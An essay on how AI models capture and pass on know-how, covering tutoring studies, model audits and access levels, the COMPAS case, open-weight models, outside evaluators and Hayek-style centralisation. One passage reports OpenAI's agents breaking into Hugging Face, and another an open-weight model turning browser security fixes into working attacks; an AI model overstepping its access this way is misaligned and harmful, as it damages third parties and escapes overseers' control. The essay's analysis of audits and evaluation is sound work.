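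KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes an experiment with three groups of students. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. A third used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints without giving away the answer. All three groups then sat an exam without AI. Compared with the textbook group, students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly but scored 17 percent worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly and did no better or worse on the exam.

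Bastani and colleagues found that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". A more capable chatbot wouldn't necessarily fix this, since students can rely on it more often. The tutor's result is in a way more discouraging, because the tutor did what a careful teacher would want and its students still learned no more than those with a textbook. Anyone who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the tutor a great success, so any study that measures people while they have help may overstate what they learn.

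Adults who already have some skill can run into the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 software developers, most of them junior, who had all used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them wrote two features using Trio and then took a quiz, but only half had an AI assistant for the coding. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors.

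*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which cites this trial for its causal evidence, reports that the AI group learned less by 0.74 standard deviations, a large difference that chance alone would produce with a probability of 0.01. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to be sure of. Because the trial had 52 people and one library, the exact size of the learning gap is uncertain.

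The Decoder reports that the developers without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand how it worked. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says that among those with AI, the people who learned most asked it follow-up questions, requested explanations, or wrote the code themselves and asked only about concepts. Those who handed the whole task over scored lowest. The researchers did not assign people to these styles, so keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

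The support agents seem to contradict this, since those who followed the suggestions most closely appear to have learned most. The difference may be in what each learner gets to see or practise. An agent who sends a suggested reply finds out within a minute how the customer takes it, and writing such replies is the skill he needs to learn. A developer who pastes in working code sees that it works but not what would have gone wrong if she had written it herself. A student who copies the answer to a maths problem hasn't practised the method. This is a guess from three very different studies, and another possible explanation is that the agents had months to learn while the developers had a single session.

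Hints written by a model can be as good as hints written by a person. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on maths problems in four subject areas with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group's learning gain was 17 percent, against about 2 percent for the group without help. The researchers found no significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors', but with around 23 people per combination of subject and type of help, they could have missed a moderate one. The tutors also only wrote hints and did not teach in person.

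### What a model can take over from the nurse

A model can supply correction more readily than any other part of apprenticeship. The hospital could have a trainee enter his own triage level for each of a few hundred past patients and only then show him the model's. The order matters, given what happened to the students who could get the answer straight away. He could practise when the nurse is at home, and his mistakes wouldn't hurt anyone. When he disagreed with the model, he could change one fact about the patient at a time to see which facts changed the model's level. He would also learn the model's errors, so somebody who knows triage should check the cases first.

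A master also decides what the apprentice should try next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial of this kind of decision in a Python course for high-school students in Taipei, which ran for about five months from January 2025. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups that had the same lessons and chatbot tutor and differed only in the sequence of problems they worked on. Students took the final exam in person, without digital devices. Any effect on the exam must therefore come from the choice of problems, which few comparisons of human and AI teaching isolate. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot helps more than a human teacher would.

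Models are much worse placed than a master to notice what a learner misses. A chatbot receives only what the trainee types, so if he hasn't looked at a man's skin, it can't know that the skin was grey. The nurse sees both the patient and the trainee. A model with a camera on the front desk might catch some of this, but all the trials described here involved text work, where the whole task is already on the screen. They can't show whether a model could teach somebody to feel a clammy wrist or get a TEA laser to fire.

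The trainee also shares the nurse's work. The support tool provided something similar, since its suggestions arrived during real conversations and the agent was responsible for what he sent. But he couldn't see how a top performer had arrived at a reply, or decide with her what to do about an unusual customer. A trainee at the front desk, by contrast, learns how long a wait the staff will accept on a bad night by working bad nights with them.

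The two cases in which a model seems to have passed on practitioners' skill both depended on detailed records of practitioners at work. The support tool learned from the chats of the company's best agents, and the maths guidance came from experts' replies paired with novices' replies to the same mistakes. The hospital's 60,000 records contain the level the nurse gave each patient but not what she said to trainees who got a level wrong. To get a model that teaches as she does, the hospital will have to start recording her teaching.

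## Who is allowed to examine the model?

The hospital in the triage example trained its own model, so its engineers can question it, look inside it and let trainees practise against it. Most hospitals would buy a model instead, and the seller might let them see only its answers.

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, gave three reasons a model can be opaque. A company may keep its model secret to protect its business. The people the model affects may lack the training to read code or mathematics. The method itself may be hard to follow, even for trained people who can see all of it.

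Secrecy may keep more of the know-how in models out of reach than the difficulty of interpreting them, which is what people usually mean when they call a model a black box. DeepMind's own researchers probed AlphaZero, Anthropic's traced how Claude adds, and Goodfire studied a model that its developer had shared. Their tools would work on many other companies' models too, but outsiders don't have the weights.

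### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues set out which methods each level of access permits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Their scheme, with further training as a separate row, looks roughly like this:

| What the examiner gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Answers only ("black box") | Put test cases to the model, and try by hand to make it fail |
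| Answers with their probabilities ("grey box") | Also see small shifts that don't change the answer, and use them to search for failures |
| Further training | Also check for abilities that the model's answers don't show |
| Use of the weights without a copy ("de facto white box") | Also run probes and almost any other calculation on the model's internal activity |
| The weights themselves ("white box") | Also keep a copy and work on it without the owner |
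| Records of how the developer built the model ("outside the box") | Check the training data, the methods and the developer's own test results |

A company can sell further training without showing anyone the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

Seeing the model's probabilities helps an examiner even with the simplest test. Suppose the triage model assigns level 3 to a man with a pulse of 90, with a probability of 0.70. When the examiner changes his pulse to 105, the probability falls to 0.52, but level 3 is still the most likely. If she sees only the answers, she will conclude that the pulse made no difference.

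Access to the weights can save an examiner a lot of work. Suppose she wants to find out which of 1,200 input numbers a model is most sensitive to. Without the weights, she has to run the model 1,201 times, once with the original input and once with each number changed. With the weights, she can calculate how steeply the output changes with each of the 1,200 numbers in one forward and one backward pass through the model, as the training program does.

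Casper and colleagues think that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's answers, partly because test cases can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out. They give the example of a language model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An examiner who sees only answers can collect cases in which it doesn't. If she can also record the model's internal activity and finds no probe that can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, she has better evidence that their politics don't affect the answers, though not proof, since her probes may have been too weak.

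Answers also come from the whole product, which may include a filter that blocks some of what the model writes. Developers train models not to show certain abilities, and a little further training can bring those abilities back. An examiner who sees a model decline to assess chest pain therefore can't tell whether it lacks the know-how. And if the company knows which cases the examiner will use, it can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

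The records can matter more than the weights. Anyone could see from the list of fields in the triage model's training data that skin colour is missing, and the hospital could publish that list without releasing any weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is less critical of access limited to the model's answers, and treats it as the minimum an auditor needs. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than opening the model up, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It would be enough for a doctor to find out whether the model ranks walk-in patients too low, provided he knows to test for that, but an engineer who wants to know why the model does this would need more.

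### A secret score in court

In 2013, police in Wisconsin found Eric Loomis driving a car used in a shooting. He denied driving it during the shooting but pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a report from a program called COMPAS that rated him a high risk to the community. COMPAS calculates its scores from some of the answers to a 137-item questionnaire. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this kept him from challenging the score's accuracy.

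The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Loomis in July 2016. It found that the report had not violated his right to due process because the judge had relied on other, independent factors. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported that the court ordered future reports to carry warnings for judges. These would state that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS rates members of minorities as high-risk too often, and that nobody had yet tested it in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

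The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Northpointe, the company that knew the secret COMPAS formula, asked to submit a brief, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused and ruled without it. One justice dissented from the refusal and describes it in a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*.

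The barrier here seems to have been ownership. A formula for scoring a questionnaire is much smaller than a neural network, and if this one was a weighted sum, it might have fitted on a page. Loomis could also have learned a good deal without seeing the formula if Northpointe had rescored his questionnaire, changing one answer at a time, and told the court the results. If a psychologist had rated him instead, his lawyer could have questioned her in much the same way, by asking what she would have said about a man ten years older. Some of her reasons might have been rationalizations, but the lawyer could have challenged them.

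### What companies disclose

Secrecy is also common among the companies that make large general-purpose models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before. The researchers had made several indicators harder to meet, which may explain part of the drop. But only 30 percent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier.

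IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size. Companies also tended to score poorly on training data, so a doctor often can't find out whether a model learned about chest pain from cardiology journals or internet forums.

A customer can still question a closed model, but the contract may restrict what they do with the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. If a hospital asked a language model about 4,000 imaginary patients and trained its own small triage model on the answers, it would need a lawyer to tell it whether the two models compete. Someone who learned triage from the nurse could teach it to others without legal advice.

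### Models that anyone can download

Nobody needs permission to examine an open-weight model, and the best of these models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, reported in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

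The lag may be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. A measured lag of four months would then be nearly eight, although badly run copies of the open models may account for some of the difference between the tests.

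Even eight months is a short wait for researchers who want to study what a strong model knows about medicine. They can eventually examine an open-weight model about as good as the closed one they couldn't, which is probably the best argument against blaming ownership. But the lag applies to general models, whose know-how comes largely from text that many companies can collect. If a company trains a triage model on one hospital's private records, no competitor is about to release an equivalent. Unless the company opens its model, that know-how may never appear in an open one.

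Many people who are free to download a model can't run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the size of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, at about 1.56 terabytes, and a recommended set-up for running it uses 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single such chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index the article cites.

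People who download the weights don't get the developer's records of how it made them, either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had little reason to exaggerate what was missing. The report does describe a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross, tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines and were preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania.

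### Examiners with legal powers, and invited ones

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission began by asking for documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in late August. One was about safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

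The Commission may have trouble using these powers fully. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again. National authorities, not the Commission, enforce the rules for most AI systems, whether or not they are built on the models the Commission oversees, and this would normally include a hospital's triage tool.

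Elsewhere, companies have started to let outsiders examine their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need approval to publish.

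OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Goodfire, the company that studied the Alzheimer's blood test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Access during development matters because tests of a finished model can miss earlier problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into the company Hugging Face, since the problem arose much earlier. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would gain from such access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangements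 are voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

These examiners are looking for danger. If METR found that Claude had an unusually good way of assessing chest pain, studying it would be outside METR's job, and METR isn't allowed to examine the architecture that might help explain it. A regulator's inspection also does little to help a trainee, unless the regulator publishes something the trainee can learn from.

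### What an employee takes with her

Employers also try to keep people's know-how to themselves, with less success. Trade secret law protects a confidential formula or a customer list, but it generally doesn't stop a former employee from using the skill and experience she gained on the job. If the triage nurse moves to another hospital, she can't take the patients' records, but she can still use her sense of who looks ill.

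An employer can go further with a non-compete clause, which bars her from working for a rival for some time after she leaves. California generally refuses to enforce these clauses, and other places often limit their length and scope. Non-compete clauses delay the use of her know-how but don't transfer it to anyone. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 anyway and reproduced the mill's spinning machinery largely from memory.

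The same is true in AI companies. When Casper and colleagues considered whether outside auditors might leak secrets, they noted that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, who bring their tacit knowledge with them.

Confidentiality rules can still keep current employees from speaking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

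A model's owner keeps its know-how and can copy the model, test it at any hour or withdraw it from everyone else. The nurse's hospital has much less control over her, since she can resign, refuse an interview or leave out the part of her know-how she is proudest of. Know-how may therefore be easier for the owner to reach in weights than in an employee's head, but harder for outsiders. A leak would quickly reverse this for outsiders, because a thief who copies the weights gets everything the model can do, while a rival who hires the nurse gets one person, who can train a few others each year.

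### What would remain without secrecy

The models would still be hard to understand without the secrecy, as DeepMind's researchers found with AlphaZero. A company that publishes its weights may also disclose little else. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release open-weight models but scored 26 and 32 on the Stanford index.

How much ownership limits access therefore depends on what someone wants to know. Loomis wanted to know what his score depended on, and could have learned much of this if Northpointe had agreed to score a few more questionnaires. An engineer who wants to recover a nurse's method from a large neural network would still have most of the work to do after the owner gave her access.

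Secrecy also protects people other than the owner. A model trained on medical records may reproduce pieces of them, so a hospital that published its triage model could expose its patients. A powerful model can also help criminals. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A company can cut off a customer who tries this with a closed model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

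Anthropic similarly says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The commercial argument is partly convincing, because a company may not pay to train a model that rivals can copy as soon as it is released, although several companies do release their weights.

These are good reasons not to publish weights, but weaker reasons to turn an examiner away. Casper and colleagues describe ways of examining a model without taking a copy. An auditor could write her tests on a mock version and send them to the company to run on the real one. She could also work at the company's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and sign confidentiality terms like those financial auditors accept. Designing a remote service that gives the auditor enough flexibility but prevents her from reconstructing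 the model is still an unsolved problem. A patient with a question about his triage level wouldn't need such a service, since the hospital could run his case again while he watched.

### The hospital that buys and the firm that trains

Ownership is probably the first barrier for a hospital that wants to examine a triage model it has bought. The seller decides whether the model shows probabilities, whether the version stays the same and whether doctors may publish their tests. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that firms buying AI tools often can't find out what content the model learned from or how the supplier monitors problems.

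The hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can ask for a fixed version, the list of fields in the training data, permission to run its own cases and notice of any change. The Stanford researchers found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest, which suggests that buyers who ask may get answers. After signing, the hospital may lack the training that Burrell described. Permission to run 1,024 test patients is of little use if nobody on the staff has time to design them or can read the results.

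A firm that trains its own model from scratch has the weights, the training records and the right to use both, so its examination is limited by its engineers' skill and the methods available. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can inspect the finished model but usually can't see the data used to train the original. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service knows exactly what it added, but the provider keeps the weights and can withdraw the model. The firm can still keep its own records and use them to train another model.

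Ownership can still be a barrier when a hospital trains its own model. The nurses whose decisions it was trained on may need permission to test it, and so may a patient who thinks it put him in the wrong place in the queue.

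## What happens to local know-how when it is pooled in one model?

The triage model learned from one hospital's records. Suppose the hospital belongs to a chain of forty, and the head office trains a single model on all their records. A new nurse at the smallest hospital can then draw on the judgement of hundreds of nurses across the chain. But the nurses at each hospital also know things that hold only there, such as which nursing home tends to send its residents in too late. Long before such models existed, economists were arguing about whether anyone can gather this kind of knowledge in one place.

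### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s some economists argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have that information.

Hayek granted that a panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but said it would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, an estate agent knows which house has just come up for sale, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. Almost everyone has some advantage of this sort over everyone else, and society benefits from it only if that person makes the decision or cooperates in it.

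People can't simply report what they know to a central planner, partly because the facts keep changing. A factory, for example, keeps running because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. Statistics also leave out details that a decision may depend on, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". That man can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the world. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

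Hayek called this local knowledge "unorganized". Economists who apply his argument to AI often add that much of this knowledge is tacit, but his argument doesn't depend on that, since the shipper in his example can tell others which steamers are half-empty.

The front desk of an emergency department depends on both know-how and news. The nurse took twenty years to learn to recognize who looks ill, and training can copy some of that skill into weights. But if the scanner broke down an hour ago, weights trained before then can't include that fact, so somebody has to give it to the model as an input. Most of Hayek's examples are news of this kind, so answering him requires live data from all forty hospitals as well as a well-trained model.

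### A headquarters and two managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what becomes of Hayek's argument if AI can move local know-how to the centre. Their mathematical model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each manager can put effort into something that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They ask who should own the cafés, where owning a café means having the final say over how to use it.

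Ownership matters because it determines what each party could do if they fell out. A manager who owns her café can carry on alone, so she can bargain for more of the profit her effort brings in, which leads her to work harder.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profit by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. It imagines the three parties joining the business in every possible order and pays each one the average of what she adds when she arrives. There are six orders. The managers can't work together without the headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager arrives before the headquarters, she adds only what she can produce alone. In one order she joins the headquarters while the other manager is missing, and in the remaining two she completes the business. Her return on some extra effort is therefore

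½ × (its value when she is alone) + ⅙ × (its value with the headquarters only) + ⅓ × (its value with everyone)

The last term is the same whoever owns the cafés. The other terms depend on two numbers. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value she creates with the headquarters that she could create alone with her own café. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters can direct both cafés together instead of one.

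Suppose some extra effort is worth $1,000 when she works with the headquarters and only her own café, and α is 0.2. If she owns the café, the first two terms come to ½ × $200 + ⅙ × $1,000, or $267. If the headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, and she gets ⅙ × λ × $1,000. The two are equal when λ is 1.6. For any α, central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α

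The headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership yields more in total. It can also yield more below the threshold if the headquarters' contribution is important enough.

All this assumes that the headquarters can use a café without its manager. To express Hayek's argument in their model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose instead that each manager has know-how that she can't hand over, and that her café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks it. Even if the headquarters owns both cafés, when it has only one manager on its side, the other café is useless to it. The multiplier never applies, and the manager's share drops to ⅙ × $1,000, or $167. The headquarters has the same incentives whether it owns the cafés or not, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

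Capture changes the result again. If the headquarters can train a model on the managers' decisions and own the know-how along with the café, the multiplier returns and so does the 1 + 3α threshold. With λ at 2, the manager's return on her $1,000 of effort, leaving out the term that never changes, is:

| Who owns the café | Know-how stays with the manager | Know-how can be transferred |
|---|---|---|
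| The manager | $267 | $267 |
| The headquarters | $167 | $333 |

Capturing local know-how in a model removes the reason that had ruled out central ownership. Whether central ownership is better then depends on how much the cafés gain from being run together.

Hayek also doubted that a single mind could take in all the relevant facts. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N sites, of which the headquarters can coordinate only K. If the sites are alike, central ownership is better when

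λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With forty sites and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle twenty sites and about 1.2 if it can handle all forty. They expect AI to raise K because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in very large collections.

In this model, know-how either moves completely or doesn't move at all. An AI model trained on the nurses' records would probably pick up some of what they know and miss the rest, a case between the table's two columns. How well central ownership works would then depend on how much the missing part matters, and the head office may find that out only after it has stopped asking the nurses.

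### Cookies, Walmart and market shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the early evidence largely fits their predictions. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used an expert system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had taken decisions away from the shops and that a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers then decided what each store would stock. The share of sales held by the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

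Most of this is evidence that ordinary computers help companies run many sites. The Mrs. Fields system combined programmed instructions with live forecasts of customer numbers, and nobody had trained it on the managers' judgement. Market shares are weak evidence of where decisions are made, because a very large chain can still leave its store managers plenty of discretion. Markets can also become concentrated for reasons unrelated to know-how, such as mergers.

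Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they call for research on whether firms that adopt AI centralise decisions. Their only example of an AI model running a business is an Anthropic experiment in which a language model made every key decision for a small online shop. The shop made no profit and some of the model's choices were comically bad, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect a later version to do much better.

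### Know-how can also flow outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb points out that much tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, in areas like marketing and supply chains, while franchise manuals have already turned many local decisions into standard procedures. If AI can bring local know-how to the centre, it can also spread the centre's know-how outwards. A restaurant owner has less need to belong to a chain if AI lets them forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does.

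Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can also favour decentralisation, but they expect centralisation to prevail where sites gain a lot from coordination and managers can do little alone. Goldfarb answers that coordination doesn't require ownership. Online platforms such as Shopify give small sellers tools for payments and logistics, and the sellers still make their own business decisions. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as long as several models compete. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI.

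Goldfarb's argument implies that a small rural hospital among the forty might no longer have to phone the head office's specialists about a difficult patient, because the pooled model would contain their know-how. That depends on who controls the model. If the head office keeps the weights to itself, or the chain buys a closed model, the rural hospital gets answers but can't study how its own nurses' practice contributed to them.

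### Know-how that nobody has yet

Both sides of this exchange treat local know-how as something that already exists and can be moved. An essay published by the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, disputes that. It argues that people's expectations and interpretations of events are part of the economy a planner would have to model, so there is nothing fixed to record. On this view, some local know-how forms only when a person has to choose.

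A nurse who sees her first case of poisoning by a drug new to the town forms an unspoken policy as she decides, and perhaps changes it with the third patient. An engineer could not have captured that policy the day before, because it did not exist yet. A pooled model could also produce an answer for the first patient. But if the hospitals adopt it, the new practice will develop from the model's answers rather than from forty nurses' separate attempts, some of which might have worked better.

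One reader of the essay replied that it explains why an economy won't be completely planned but doesn't rule out one that is far more centralised than today's, which is all that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim. The reply seems fair. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that humans may keep an advantage in rare cases and in reading faces and voices, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, but they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy.

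The Cosmos Institute's essay also argues that training data reflect the judgement of whoever decided what to measure. Pooling adds to this problem, because forty hospitals have to agree on what a record contains. If three of them note whether the patient could walk to the chair without help, the engineers may drop that field because the other thirty-seven leave it blank. The pooled model would then be trained on more patients than a model from one of those three hospitals, but with less information about each patient. Hayek made a similar complaint about statistics.

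### Averaging differences away

Suppose that one of the forty hospitals is high in the mountains, where healthy people have lower oxygen readings. A reading of 91 is normal there, and the nurses put patients with that reading at level 4 if nothing else is wrong. Nurses at the other hospitals put such patients at level 2. The head office's records contain 200 of these patients from the mountain hospital and 20 from each of the other thirty-nine, which makes 980 in all. If the records contain nothing else that distinguishes the two groups, the model gets the lowest loss by matching the proportions. It will give level 4 a probability of about 0.20 and level 2 about 0.80, so it will treat every one of the mountain patients as more urgent than the nurses there would.

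The mountain nurses' practice is still in the weights, but nobody can recognise it there. If the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.20, one hospital might do things differently, or nurses everywhere might hesitate and choose level 4 one time in five. No amount of querying can distinguish these explanations if the model's input is the same for every case.

A field that names the hospital would solve most of this. The model could then learn the mountain practice from the mountain hospital's 200 patients, and an engineer could run the same 1,024 imaginary patients through it forty times, changing only the name of the hospital. She would see that the mountain hospital treats low oxygen readings differently, which its own nurses may not know if they have never worked elsewhere. Pooling would then have made this local know-how easier to find than it was in the nurses' heads. But she would still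 need somebody to tell her that altitude is the reason, or she wouldn't know what to do when a second mountain hospital joined the chain.

Some differences between hospitals are bad habits, and averaging them out is an improvement, as it was with Goldberg's psychologists. To tell a bad habit from a sensible response to local conditions, the head office would have to look beyond the records to what happened to the patients afterwards.

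It may also matter how much of the data each group supplies. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied this in a mathematical model where everyone starts with a rough estimate of some truth and keeps revising it by averaging the views of people around them. People listen more to their own group, so a majority gains more influence than its numbers justify. An AI system trains on everyone's current views, and everyone gives its output some weight.

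To illustrate their formula with invented numbers, suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and people are twice as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group. If everybody's original information counted equally, the majority's would get 67 percent of the weight in the final view. Without AI, it gets 71 percent. Now suppose people base half of each revision on the AI system, and half of the system's output each time comes from fresh data. If the system draws on the two groups in proportion to their size, the majority's weight falls to 69 percent, so pooling helps. If 90 percent of the system's data come from the majority, the majority's weight rises to 82 percent.

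When the system updates very quickly, Acemoglu and colleagues find that no choice of data reliably helps across all plausible patterns of contact between people, because the system increasingly trains on views it has shaped. They also find that separate systems, each trained on the people who know most about a particular topic, are always better than no system, and that replacing them with one system for everybody makes learning worse on at least one topic. On this reasoning, the chain should keep a mountain model.

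The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the single system gives each group the same weight on every topic. A large model trained on records labelled by source might learn to rely on the mountain hospital about oxygen and on the city hospitals about stabbings. The result is therefore most worrying for models whose builders have discarded those labels. Rare practices could be at risk even when the builders keep them, because there may be too few examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2023 study which found that language models struggle with the "long tail" of things that seldom come up. Models have improved since then, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to learn more and more of this knowledge.

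A trainee who gets an answer from a pooled model also doesn't learn whose practice it is. The suggestion alone is often enough, and the customer support tool helped newcomers without telling them which agent a suggestion came from. But a nurse who hears from a colleague that 91 is a normal reading can ask where the colleague used to work, and so find out when the advice doesn't apply.

### Knowledge collapse

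If nurses everywhere rely on the pooled model, they may stop learning the know-how it was supposed to pool. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how this could happen even when the AI gives excellent advice.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how heart attacks present, from knowledge of a particular context, such as this patient's condition tonight. A good decision needs both, and in their model, knowing the context is worth nothing without the general knowledge to interpret it. When a nurse works hard on one patient, she also learns a little about patients in general, and everyone benefits when that knowledge is shared. But she does the work to get this patient right, not for the wider benefit.

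An AI system that tells her what is wrong with this patient removes much of her reason to work it out. Today's patient does at least as well as before. But she no longer adds to the general knowledge that the next generation of nurses will inherit, and that knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. Acemoglu and colleagues track it with an equation that has roughly this form:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + n) + D

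X measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, n is what people's learning adds to it in one generation, and D is how much the world changes. The next generation's X is 1 / (1/(X + n) + D). If X is 4, n is 1 and D is 0.05, this is 1 / (1/5 + 0.05), so X stays at 4. If people rely on AI and learn half as much, n is 0.5 and X falls to about 3.7 in the next generation. If n stayed at 0.5, X would settle near 2.9.

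It wouldn't stay there, because people with less general knowledge learn less from studying a particular case, so they make less effort and n falls again. Whether this stops depends on how sharply people respond. If a 1 percent drop in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4 percent, X settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4 percent, X can still settle at a lower level, but a community that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, and more accurate AI raises the amount it needs to avoid this. Once the AI's accuracy passes a certain point, every community loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. People are therefore best off with moderately accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could withhold the advice until general knowledge has recovered and then limit how accurate it may be.

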